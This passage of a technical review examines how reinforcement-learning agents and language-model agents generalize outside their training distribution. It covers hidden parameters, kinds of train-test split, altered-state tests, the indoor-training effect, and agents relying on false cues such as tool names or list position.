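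Irpan and Song describe two kinds of remedy. The first is to add the hidden parameter to the observation, which they consider impractical in general but useful for understanding the problem. The second is to give the policy a memory of earlier states and actions. If the drone remembers its last velocity and action, it can calculate gravity:

g = a − (v′ − v)

| Policy | Points lost in the first step | Points lost in each later step |
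|---|---|---|
| Always uses 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Observes gravity | 0 | 0 |
| Remembers the previous step | 6.25 | 0 |

Over 100 steps, the three policies lose 625, 0 and 6.25 points. Memory doesn't fully restore the principle, because the drone has to choose its first action before it has any evidence. That choice has little effect on a long flight, but it would matter a lot if the first action were a jump across a gap.

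Neural networks can learn to use memory in this way. Irpan and Song cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which a network with memory, trained under many different dynamics, learned to encode the hidden parameters in its internal state. Yu and colleagues instead trained a policy that receives the true parameters, and a second model that estimates them from recent experience when the policy is in use. Atari agents often receive the last four images instead of one, which gives them a similar short memory.

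These four images matter for the altered games because they show, for example, whether the cars in Freeway are moving, which a single image can't. In Seaquest, the submarine normally has to surface for air. A policy that surfaces at regular intervals wastes time when the oxygen is unlimited, but one that surfaces when the gauge is low works well in both versions, because the gauge never gets low with unlimited oxygen. Making a game easier can therefore change the best sequence of actions without changing the best rule for choosing them.

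CausalWorld has the same problem because its block masses are hidden. A memoryless policy that fails on heavy blocks may therefore be doing as well as any memoryless policy could across the range of masses.

Irpan and Song acknowledge that a policy with the best average return may be good enough for someone who wants robustness, even if it is not optimal in any single task. Their objection is mainly theoretical. With few training tasks, a network can learn the best policy for each. As the number of tasks grows, the network has to move towards a compromise, and its training score falls for reasons unrelated to how well it generalizes.

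### Beyond the training distribution

Irpan and Song discuss only training and test tasks from the same distribution, but the principle applies to any collection of tasks. If no single policy is optimal in all of them, some loss is unavoidable.

Satisfying the principle implies less outside the training distribution. Suppose the drone has a memory and trains only with gravities of 5 and 10. It could learn the formula for g, or it could learn to use 5 if gravity seems weak and 10 if it seems strong. Either rule makes the drone perfect in training after the first step. At a gravity of 7, a drone using the formula still loses nothing after the first step, but one using the two-case rule loses 4 points per step if it uses 5 and 9 if it uses 10.

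Some policy is optimal at all three gravities, so the test at 7 satisfies the principle as well as any test with hidden gravity can. But training gave no reason to prefer the formula to the rule with two cases. A large enough sample of training gravities from the whole range between 5 and 10 would have shown that the rule with two cases fails.

CoinRun illustrates the same limit. Going to the coin is optimal both in the original levels and in those with the coin moved, so the test satisfies the principle, yet the agents still fail the test. Irpan and Song stress that a policy with the highest training return need not have the highest return over all tasks. The principle can excuse a failure when no policy could have succeeded, but the existence of a suitable policy doesn't show that the agent could have learned it.

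The part of the task that changes gives a first indication of whether a common optimal policy exists. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the reward, among others. New starting states do not rule out a common optimal policy, because a policy that is optimal from every state remains optimal wherever it starts. New rewards often require new behaviour, and the agent needs some way of knowing about them. The taxonomy's example of new transitions is a grid world whose obstacles first stand still and later move one cell per step. A single image of the grid cannot show whether the obstacles move, so the agent may again need memory.

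### Kinds of train-test split

Knowing how the drone's training and test conditions relate makes its test at a gravity of 7 easier to compare with other tests. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a benchmark as a collection of tasks that differ in a context, such as a level number or a set of physical parameters. "Zero-shot" means that the agent trains on some contexts and is tested on others without further training. The policy may or may not be able to observe the context.

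They distinguish three basic relations between training and test: the contexts can be identical, come from the same distribution, or come from different distributions. Within the last group, they separate interpolation from extrapolation and treat new combinations of familiar values as a further type. Applied to the drone, with wind as a second factor, the splits could look like this:

| Split | Training | Test |
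|---|---|---|
| Identical | Gravity 10 | Gravity 10 |
| Same distribution | 200 random gravities between 5 and 10 | New random gravities between 5 and 10 |
| Interpolation | Gravities 5 and 10 | Gravity 7 |
| Extrapolation | Gravities between 5 and 10 | Gravity 15 |
| New combination | Gravity 5 with and without wind, gravity 10 without wind | Gravity 10 with wind |

The second row imitates Procgen, where researchers usually train agents on 200 levels of a game and then test them on the full distribution of levels. Ordinary Atari research belongs in the first row, because it trains and tests agents on the same version of a game. Kirk and colleagues think this practice has produced policies that often fail after slight changes to the game. HackAtari keeps the single training version but changes the test. This is a demanding out-of-distribution test because an agent trained in only one context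 cannot learn how a change of context affects the game.

A test may also change one factor or several. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining randomly generated levels with factors that the experimenter can control, because the experimenter can't tell from a level's number what has changed. Two levels with neighbouring numbers might have nothing in common, whereas a gravity of 7 lies between 5 and 10. They also warn against claiming better generalization without naming the type, since a method that improves one type could worsen another.

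Researchers often summarize a test by the generalization gap, the training score minus the test score. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random in both settings has a gap of zero. The gap can also mislead when the test is easier or harder than training, so it is a poor measure for HackAtari. If an agent scores 60 out of a possible 100 in the original game and 60 out of a possible 120 in an easier version, the gap is zero, although the agent's score has fallen from 60% to 50% of the maximum. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score.

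### Altered states that may never arise

An experimenter who can set any variable to any value can also create situations that make no sense. The problem is easiest to see in methods that alter single states. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, present such a method for checking whether a trained policy relies on a false cue. It works in four steps:

1. Find critical states, which the policy values more highly than any state it could reach in one step. In these states, the agent is often about to complete part of its task.
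2. Set one feature of such a state to a different value by hard intervention, and keep the altered state if it was rare in recorded play.
3. Run the policy from the altered state for a few steps.
4. Run other policies, trained with different subsets of the features, from the same state. If one of them does much better, report that the original policy relies on a false cue there.

In one test, Gajcin and Dusparic used a taxi that has to take a passenger to a destination in a small grid. The observation includes a description of the passenger, which influences the destination. They trained a policy to use the description instead of the destination by randomizing the destination feature during training. They then used ReCCoVER to examine 16 critical states, with an average of 8.8 altered versions each, and detected the policy's reliance on the description in four states, all of which had the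 taxi at the destination and about to let the passenger out. The method found no problem in states where the taxi was picking the passenger up, because the destination doesn't matter there.

The choice of variable mattered because the description influences the destination. Giving each trip a new kind of passenger would change both together, and the faulty policy would still succeed. Setting the destination directly removes the description's influence on it.

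The second test involved a car at a traffic light. A policy that copied the car in front ran a red light when that car did. A policy that ignored the other car's action stopped correctly, but it couldn't have driven the whole route, because avoiding a collision requires knowing what the car in front is doing. The same feature can therefore mislead a policy in one state and be necessary in another, so saying only that a policy "relies on" the feature is too crude.

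Step 2 favours strange states by design. ReCCoVER scores a state's novelty as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state occurred in recorded play, and gives unseen states a score of 1. Both experiments required a score above 0.9, which excludes any state that occurred more than once, since two occurrences give a score of only 0.71. The remaining states include the unusual situations that a test should cover, but also impossible ones, which never appear in the record.

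Gajcin and Dusparic recognize part of this problem. An intervention might move the goal somewhere the agent cannot reach, and the policy would then fail whether or not it was flawed. The comparison in step 4 deals with this case, since every other policy would fail too.

But a solvable state can still be impossible. Suppose an altered driving scene combines a dark sky with bright sunlight on the road. A policy that ignores the sky would steer correctly, so a policy that uses the sky would compare badly, although no road will ever look like this. The result would be good evidence that the policy uses the sky, but it wouldn't be evidence that the policy will ever cause an accident. To predict accidents, a tester also needs to know which combinations can occur.

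These experiments are small. The researchers planted the false cues themselves, examined only three or four subsets of features, and ran the policies for three steps in the taxi task and one in the traffic task. After they retrained the policies to use the right features in the problematic states, ReCCoVER found no false cues in either task.

### Training without the test's noise

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found many cases in which agents did better on a test with a disturbance after training without it, although training under the same disturbance seems the obvious way to prepare. They compare this to learning tennis indoors before playing outdoors in the wind.

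They built simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, in which a program can list every possible state and the probability of every transition. They then added noise to these probabilities. If p is the original probability of moving to a certain state and N the number of states, the new probability is

(N·p + δ) / (N + sum of all the δ's)

Each δ is a random number with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise), and the program draws new ones before each game. This is a soft intervention because the next state still depends on the current state and the action. It also allows some transitions that the game's rules exclude.

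In each noisy game, Bono and colleagues compared an agent trained in that game with one trained in the version without noise. They used two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, which store a separate value for each action in each state. For each condition, they trained 500 agents for 1,000 games and averaged the results. The 60 environments varied in noise, layout, and the behaviour of the ghosts and the opponent's paddle.

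On the largest of the three Pac-Man layouts, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than those trained with it, at both noise levels and with both algorithms. In Pong and Breakout they did at least as well. The effect also appeared with more natural changes. In a Pac-Man game whose ghosts could teleport, agents trained with ordinary ghosts beat those trained with teleporting ones. In some cases, however, training in the test environment was better.

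A rough calculation suggests why noise of this kind may be unnecessary in training. The formula can produce negative probabilities, so suppose that the program replaces them with zero. With many states, the transitions that break the rules then have a total probability ε of about 4% at low noise and 17% at high noise. Because the program draws new noise for every game, no illegal jump is more likely than any other in the long run. The value of an action is then approximately

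(1 − ε) · (expected value under the normal rules) + ε · (average value of all states)

The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The factor 1 − ε makes later rewards count for less, as if the discount factor had fallen from 0.9 to about 0.87 or 0.75. The best policy should therefore be similar with and without noise, except where the jumps affect how long a game is worth prolonging. An agent trained without noise can learn nearly the same behavior, with fewer random events to make learning harder.

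This also indicates that the effect should disappear with unlimited experience and a learning rate that falls at a suitable pace, because Q-learning then finds the best policy for a fixed environment, and training elsewhere could not improve on it. These agents had 1,000 games and a constant learning rate. The effect therefore concerns how much an agent learns from limited experience, and is compatible with the test environment containing all the information an agent needs.

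Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the states and actions that the agents explored. For each pair of agents, they calculated the share of state-action combinations that only one had tried. This share was larger on average where training in the noisy game was better. Apparently, an agent trained without noise can do well if it has practised in the situations that the noise will produce, and does worse if the noise leads to unfamiliar ones.

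The reported correlations don't fit this explanation. The correlation between the share and the advantage of training without noise is 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. Taken literally, this means the advantage grew as exploration differed more. The group averages show the opposite, so the positive sign may be an error or result from how the measures were defined, but the explanation needs a clearer test.

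It is also uncertain how far the effect extends to neural networks. A supplementary experiment with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, gave similar results in Pac-Man, but Bono and colleagues still list deep reinforcement learning among the open questions.

*DRED* (2024) reports a counterexample where changing the training distribution did harm. It tested a method that trains on some levels more often than others in 16 Procgen games. In three of the games, the method scored no better than uniform sampling in the test and worse on the training levels. In Miner, one of the three, the changed distribution kept test scores from rising further even when the researchers added more levels. The agents did well under the distribution they had trained on, so the learning algorithm did not cause the problem.

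HackAtari shows the dangers of training in a single version, while the indoor-training effect shows its benefits. These findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of variation. When the opponent's paddle in Pong is stopped, it no longer moves with the ball, so the agent gets evidence about which one to follow. Random jumps in Pac-Man mostly make the existing evidence harder to read. Whether more variation in training helps depends on whether it adds evidence or obscures it, and matching the test's noise is neither always necessary nor always best.

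### Conditions for a fair test

These cases suggest six conditions for a fair test outside the training distribution:

1. **A common optimal policy.** At least one policy of the kind under test should be optimal, or very nearly so, in all training and test environments.
2. **Enough information to act on.** The agent should be able to observe whatever determines the best action, or to work it out from memory before a mistake becomes costly.
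3. **Revealing variation in training.** The training environments should contain some difference from which a learner could have discovered what the test requires.
4. **Meaningful altered states.** The test should use situations that could arise where someone intends to use the agent.
5. **A stated size.** The tester should say how large the intervention is compared with the variation in training, and preferably report results for several sizes, because a test with no limit can make even a negligible dependence look disastrous.
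6. **No tuning on the test.** Nobody should use the test environments to choose the agent, its settings or the method.

The third condition is the most disputed. The 2025 HackAtari paper in effect rejects it, since its agents trained on only one version of each game. As in CoinRun, the condition matters for judging a learning algorithm but not for deciding whether to use a particular agent. A benchmark that requires an untrained network to prefer certain kinds of rules should specify which kinds. One could argue that an intelligent learner should prefer simple, general rules without evidence from training, as people seem to do, but people's preferences come from long experience.

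The first condition can also be disputed. Researchers who want a robust policy often accept a compromise that is not optimal in any environment, and testing such a policy is reasonable. Its score should then be compared with that of the best achievable compromise, which loses 6.25 points per step in the drone example, and not with that of a policy that knows the gravity and loses nothing.

The fourth condition excludes impossible states when the tester wants to predict how the agent will perform. Such states can still help the tester find out what a policy responds to.

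Researchers agree more on the need to state an intervention's size than on how to measure it. Bono and colleagues use the standard deviation of the noise as a distance between environments, and object that other benchmarks have no clear measure. But a single number doesn't show the direction of the change. In the linear example with two covariates, the same amount of added noise was harmless on one covariate but ruinous on the other.

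The strict zero-shot setting of Kirk and colleagues allows no data from the test environments, even for tuning. This rules out methods that adjust to a small sample from the new environment, although such a sample is often available in practice. Allowing one is reasonable if every method receives the same sample and the final score comes from environments that none of them has used.

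## Language-model agents trained across many environments

A language model can act as an agent by reading a description of the current state and writing its next action as text. A program carries out the action and returns a new description. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. They often then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate recorded examples. Later, they train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks.

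Language-model agents can learn to rely on false cues for the same reason other agents do. If the right tool for a task is always called "search" in training, an agent that has learned the name earns the same reward as one that reads the tool's description. But text has no fixed list of variables to intervene on, and researchers rarely know what a model read in pretraining.

### Training in one domain and testing in the others

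Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained agents in one of four text environments at a time and tested them in the others:

- **WebShop:** find and buy a product that matches a request.
- **Sokoban:** push a box to a target in a small grid without getting it stuck.
- **ALFWorld:** do household tasks, such as putting two knives in a drawer.
- **SciWorld:** carry out experiments in a simulated laboratory.

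Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each task, the training method sampled eight attempts and made the actions in the more successful ones more likely. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They trained the basic model briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop. They trained the warmed-up model to imitate both expert solutions in SciWorld and the basic model's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

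The table shows the results for the warmed-up model, with changes in percentage points. The averages in the third column come from the paper's success rates.

| Training domain | Change in that domain | Average change in the other three | Characters per state | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
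| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Training in any of these domains lowered success in the other three, so better generalization here means a smaller loss. Liu and colleagues link smaller losses to training domains with more information in each state and harder planning. They measure information in characters and planning difficulty by the average number of steps, counting every failed attempt as 50. Realism seemed to matter little, since training on the abstract puzzles of Sokoban did less harm than training on ALFWorld's household tasks.

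Four domains are too few to separate the effects of these two properties from those of other differences between the domains, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The measures are also rough. Because failures are counted as 50 steps, the planning measure partly reflects how often the starting model fails. The paper's example of a Sokoban state consists largely of the game's rules and a list of walls, so its length is a poor measure of how much new information the agent has to process at each step.

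Another possible explanation is that agents lose more in other environments when they learn more in training. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, which raised its gain in Sokoban to 68.4 points and its average loss elsewhere from 3.7 to 4.7 points. Training on WebShop caused the same loss with less than half the gain, so the amount learned matters but does not fully explain the losses.

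### Irrelevant text as an intervention

Liu and colleagues then changed the amount of information directly, by adding irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, they added sentences about extra household objects, in random places. In WebShop, they added advertisements, trivial product details and products that the agent could not select. In Sokoban, they added objects outside the room, such as a pile of rubble beyond the wall. The rules and rewards stayed the same.

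The next table gives average success rates, in percent, in the domains not used for this round of training. The basic model's averages exclude SciWorld, where it hardly ever succeeded.

| Starting model | Training domain | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Basic | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
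| Basic | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Warmed-up | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added text reduced the loss in all six cases and nearly eliminated it in one. Gains in the training domain changed by at most four points. For the basic model, the paper reports relative improvements of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, but its own formula and success rates give about 20%, 22% and 30%.

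In the block MDPs of Zhang and colleagues, the added text would belong to η, the irrelevant part of the observation. A program draws the text at random, regardless of the right action, so adding it is close to a hard intervention on an irrelevant variable. Unlike colour in Colored MNIST, which predicted the label before anyone intervened on it, the added text never predicted anything, so adding it cannot break an existing false correlation with the reward. The agent may instead learn to find relevant facts among distractions, or learn not to rely on where a sentence appears.

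Adding ten sentences to a state is loosely comparable to intervening on one variable, because it simultaneously lengthens the state, moves the relevant sentences apart and changes which words are common. Adding the same fixed paragraph to every state would help to separate these effects, because it would increase the length without adding variety.

The text may not always be irrelevant either. The list of extra objects for ALFWorld includes knives, and the procedure Liu and colleagues describe has no step to exclude objects the agent is looking for. If the task is to find two knives, a sentence about a nonexistent knife near the sink gives false information about a relevant variable.

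### More training environments

Zhang and colleagues tried to use only two or three training environments, while research on language models often uses hundreds. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments, which are programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting numbers or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. They trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing the smaller ones. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments.

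Larger sets of environments led to better test results for all four models. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from new kinds of problem and not just from more data. But these problems require a single answer rather than a series of actions.

*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar trend for agents that use software tools. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four sets of test tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains beyond 500. The bounds for linear predictors do not show how many environments are enough here, because nobody can count the false cues in such text.

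Training in one environment can lower an agent's performance in another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments. Within WebShop, training the larger model only on easy tasks raised its success on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. But training in one environment raised scores in the others by an average of about 3 points, and after training in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

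Xi and colleagues attribute this fall to a list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. They argue that the agent came to depend on the list and then struggled in WebShop, which does not provide one. This explanation fits the idea of a false cue, but the two environments also differ in many other ways. Removing only the list from BabyAI would be a more direct test.

The version of WebShop that Liu and colleagues used does list the valid actions. Two studies can therefore report results on the same benchmark even though their agents receive different information.

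### Renamed tools and other controlled edits

Changing only one feature of an environment makes a result easier to interpret. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, replaced the names of the available actions in 16 environments with synonyms or meaningless symbols. They kept the tasks, the effects of each action and the detailed descriptions the same. The trained agents had learned by imitating recorded examples, not by reinforcement learning.

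In WebShop, one such agent with 14 billion parameters scored 61.2 with the original names but only 4.4 and 3.1 with the two sets of new names. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0 with the original names and 56.4 and 50.5 with the new ones. Some trained agents kept trying to use the old names.

A tool's name normally depends on what the tool does, which helps to classify the edits:

| Edit | Type |
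|---|---|
| "search" becomes "find" | soft |
| "search" becomes a meaningless symbol | hard |
| "search" and "click" exchange names | soft |
| The tools appear in random order | hard |
| The user's request contains typing errors | soft |

Exchanging names is the harshest of these edits, because it makes the names misleading, like the reversed colours in Colored MNIST.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, also tested agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one of their edits, they added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool under a new name, and the request asked for the better option. This changes which action is best, so it intervenes on a relevant variable. The results for a model with 3 billion parameters, in percent of correct calls, were:

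| Training | Tool names in the test | No edit | Better tool added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | original | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| One interface | original | 73.3 | 29.3 |
| One interface | neutral | 70.7 | 46.0 |
| Varied interfaces | neutral | 74.0 | 51.5 |
| Varied interfaces with a consistency penalty | neutral | 74.9 | 53.6 |

Neutral names such as "function_01" carry no information about the tool. The varied interfaces also shuffled the tools and included an inferior copy of each. The consistency penalty discourages the model from assigning different probabilities to equivalent tools in two versions of an interface.

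Replacing the names in the test improved the score most, by 16.7 points, without any change in training. Varied interfaces added another 5.5 points and the penalty 2.1. A newer model with 4 billion parameters did not have this problem, scoring 84.8% both with and without the edit after training with one interface. Tajdini and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so small differences may not be reliable.

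How the researchers varied the tools also mattered. When they added one similar tool in training without shuffling the list, the agent was right 70.8% of the time if the correct tool came first, but only 16.5% of the time if the more expensive one did. If the correct tool usually came first in training, adding the similar tool had made list position a false cue.

In a harder version of the test, the request expressed no preference, but only the cheaper or faster tool counted as correct. Training had never rewarded a preference for such tools, so a low score on this version is weak evidence that the agent relied on a false cue.

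### When a test domain is "unseen"

A domain kept out of reinforcement learning is not necessarily new to the model, because all these results come from models already pretrained on a large amount of text. WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld were public before Llama 3.1, so its pretraining data may have included their code, example tasks or papers about them. The rules of Sokoban are certainly not new to these models.

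The word "unseen" is even less accurate for Liu and colleagues' warmed-up model, which had already practised in every domain except Sokoban. After training in Sokoban, the basic model's success rate in WebShop fell by 56.4%, while the warmed-up model's fell by 11.2%. After training in WebShop, the basic model's success rate in Sokoban rose by 2.4%, while the warmed-up model's fell by 36.2%. The same training and test can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on what the model learned before. Differences in pretraining could have similar effects, but outsiders usually cannot check for them.

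The added text looks less helpful in Sokoban, the only domain on which neither starting model had been trained. It lowered scores there in two comparisons and raised them in two, and the average change was almost zero. In the other domains, it may have mainly helped the agents retain what they had already learned.

A paired test avoids part of this problem by having the same model attempt the same task twice, with one feature changed. The model's earlier knowledge is the same both times. If renaming an action lowers the model's score even though the description still explains what the action does, the model relied on the old name, wherever it learned to do so. *AgentPerturb* (2026) takes this approach, editing one target at a time while preserving the goal and at least one valid way to reach it.

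To find out whether training caused the reliance, researchers can run the paired test before and after training. In ALFWorld, Gu and colleagues tested a model with 14 billion parameters in this way:

| Model | Original names | Average with new names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before imitation training | 50.5 | 47.0 | 3.5 |
| After imitation training | 55.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 |

Training improved the agent's score with the original names but lowered it with the new ones. By contrast, when Tajdini and colleagues tested an agent with a better tool added, the drop was already 39.5 points before reinforcement learning and 44.0 after.

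Even a paired edit may change more than one thing, since a new name can be rarer or suggest a slightly different action. Untrained models help check for this, because they should do about as well with either name. Gu and colleagues treat GPT-5-mini as untrained, but its WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with one set of new names. Those names may have made the task harder, or the model may have learned the original ones from data that OpenAI has not disclosed.
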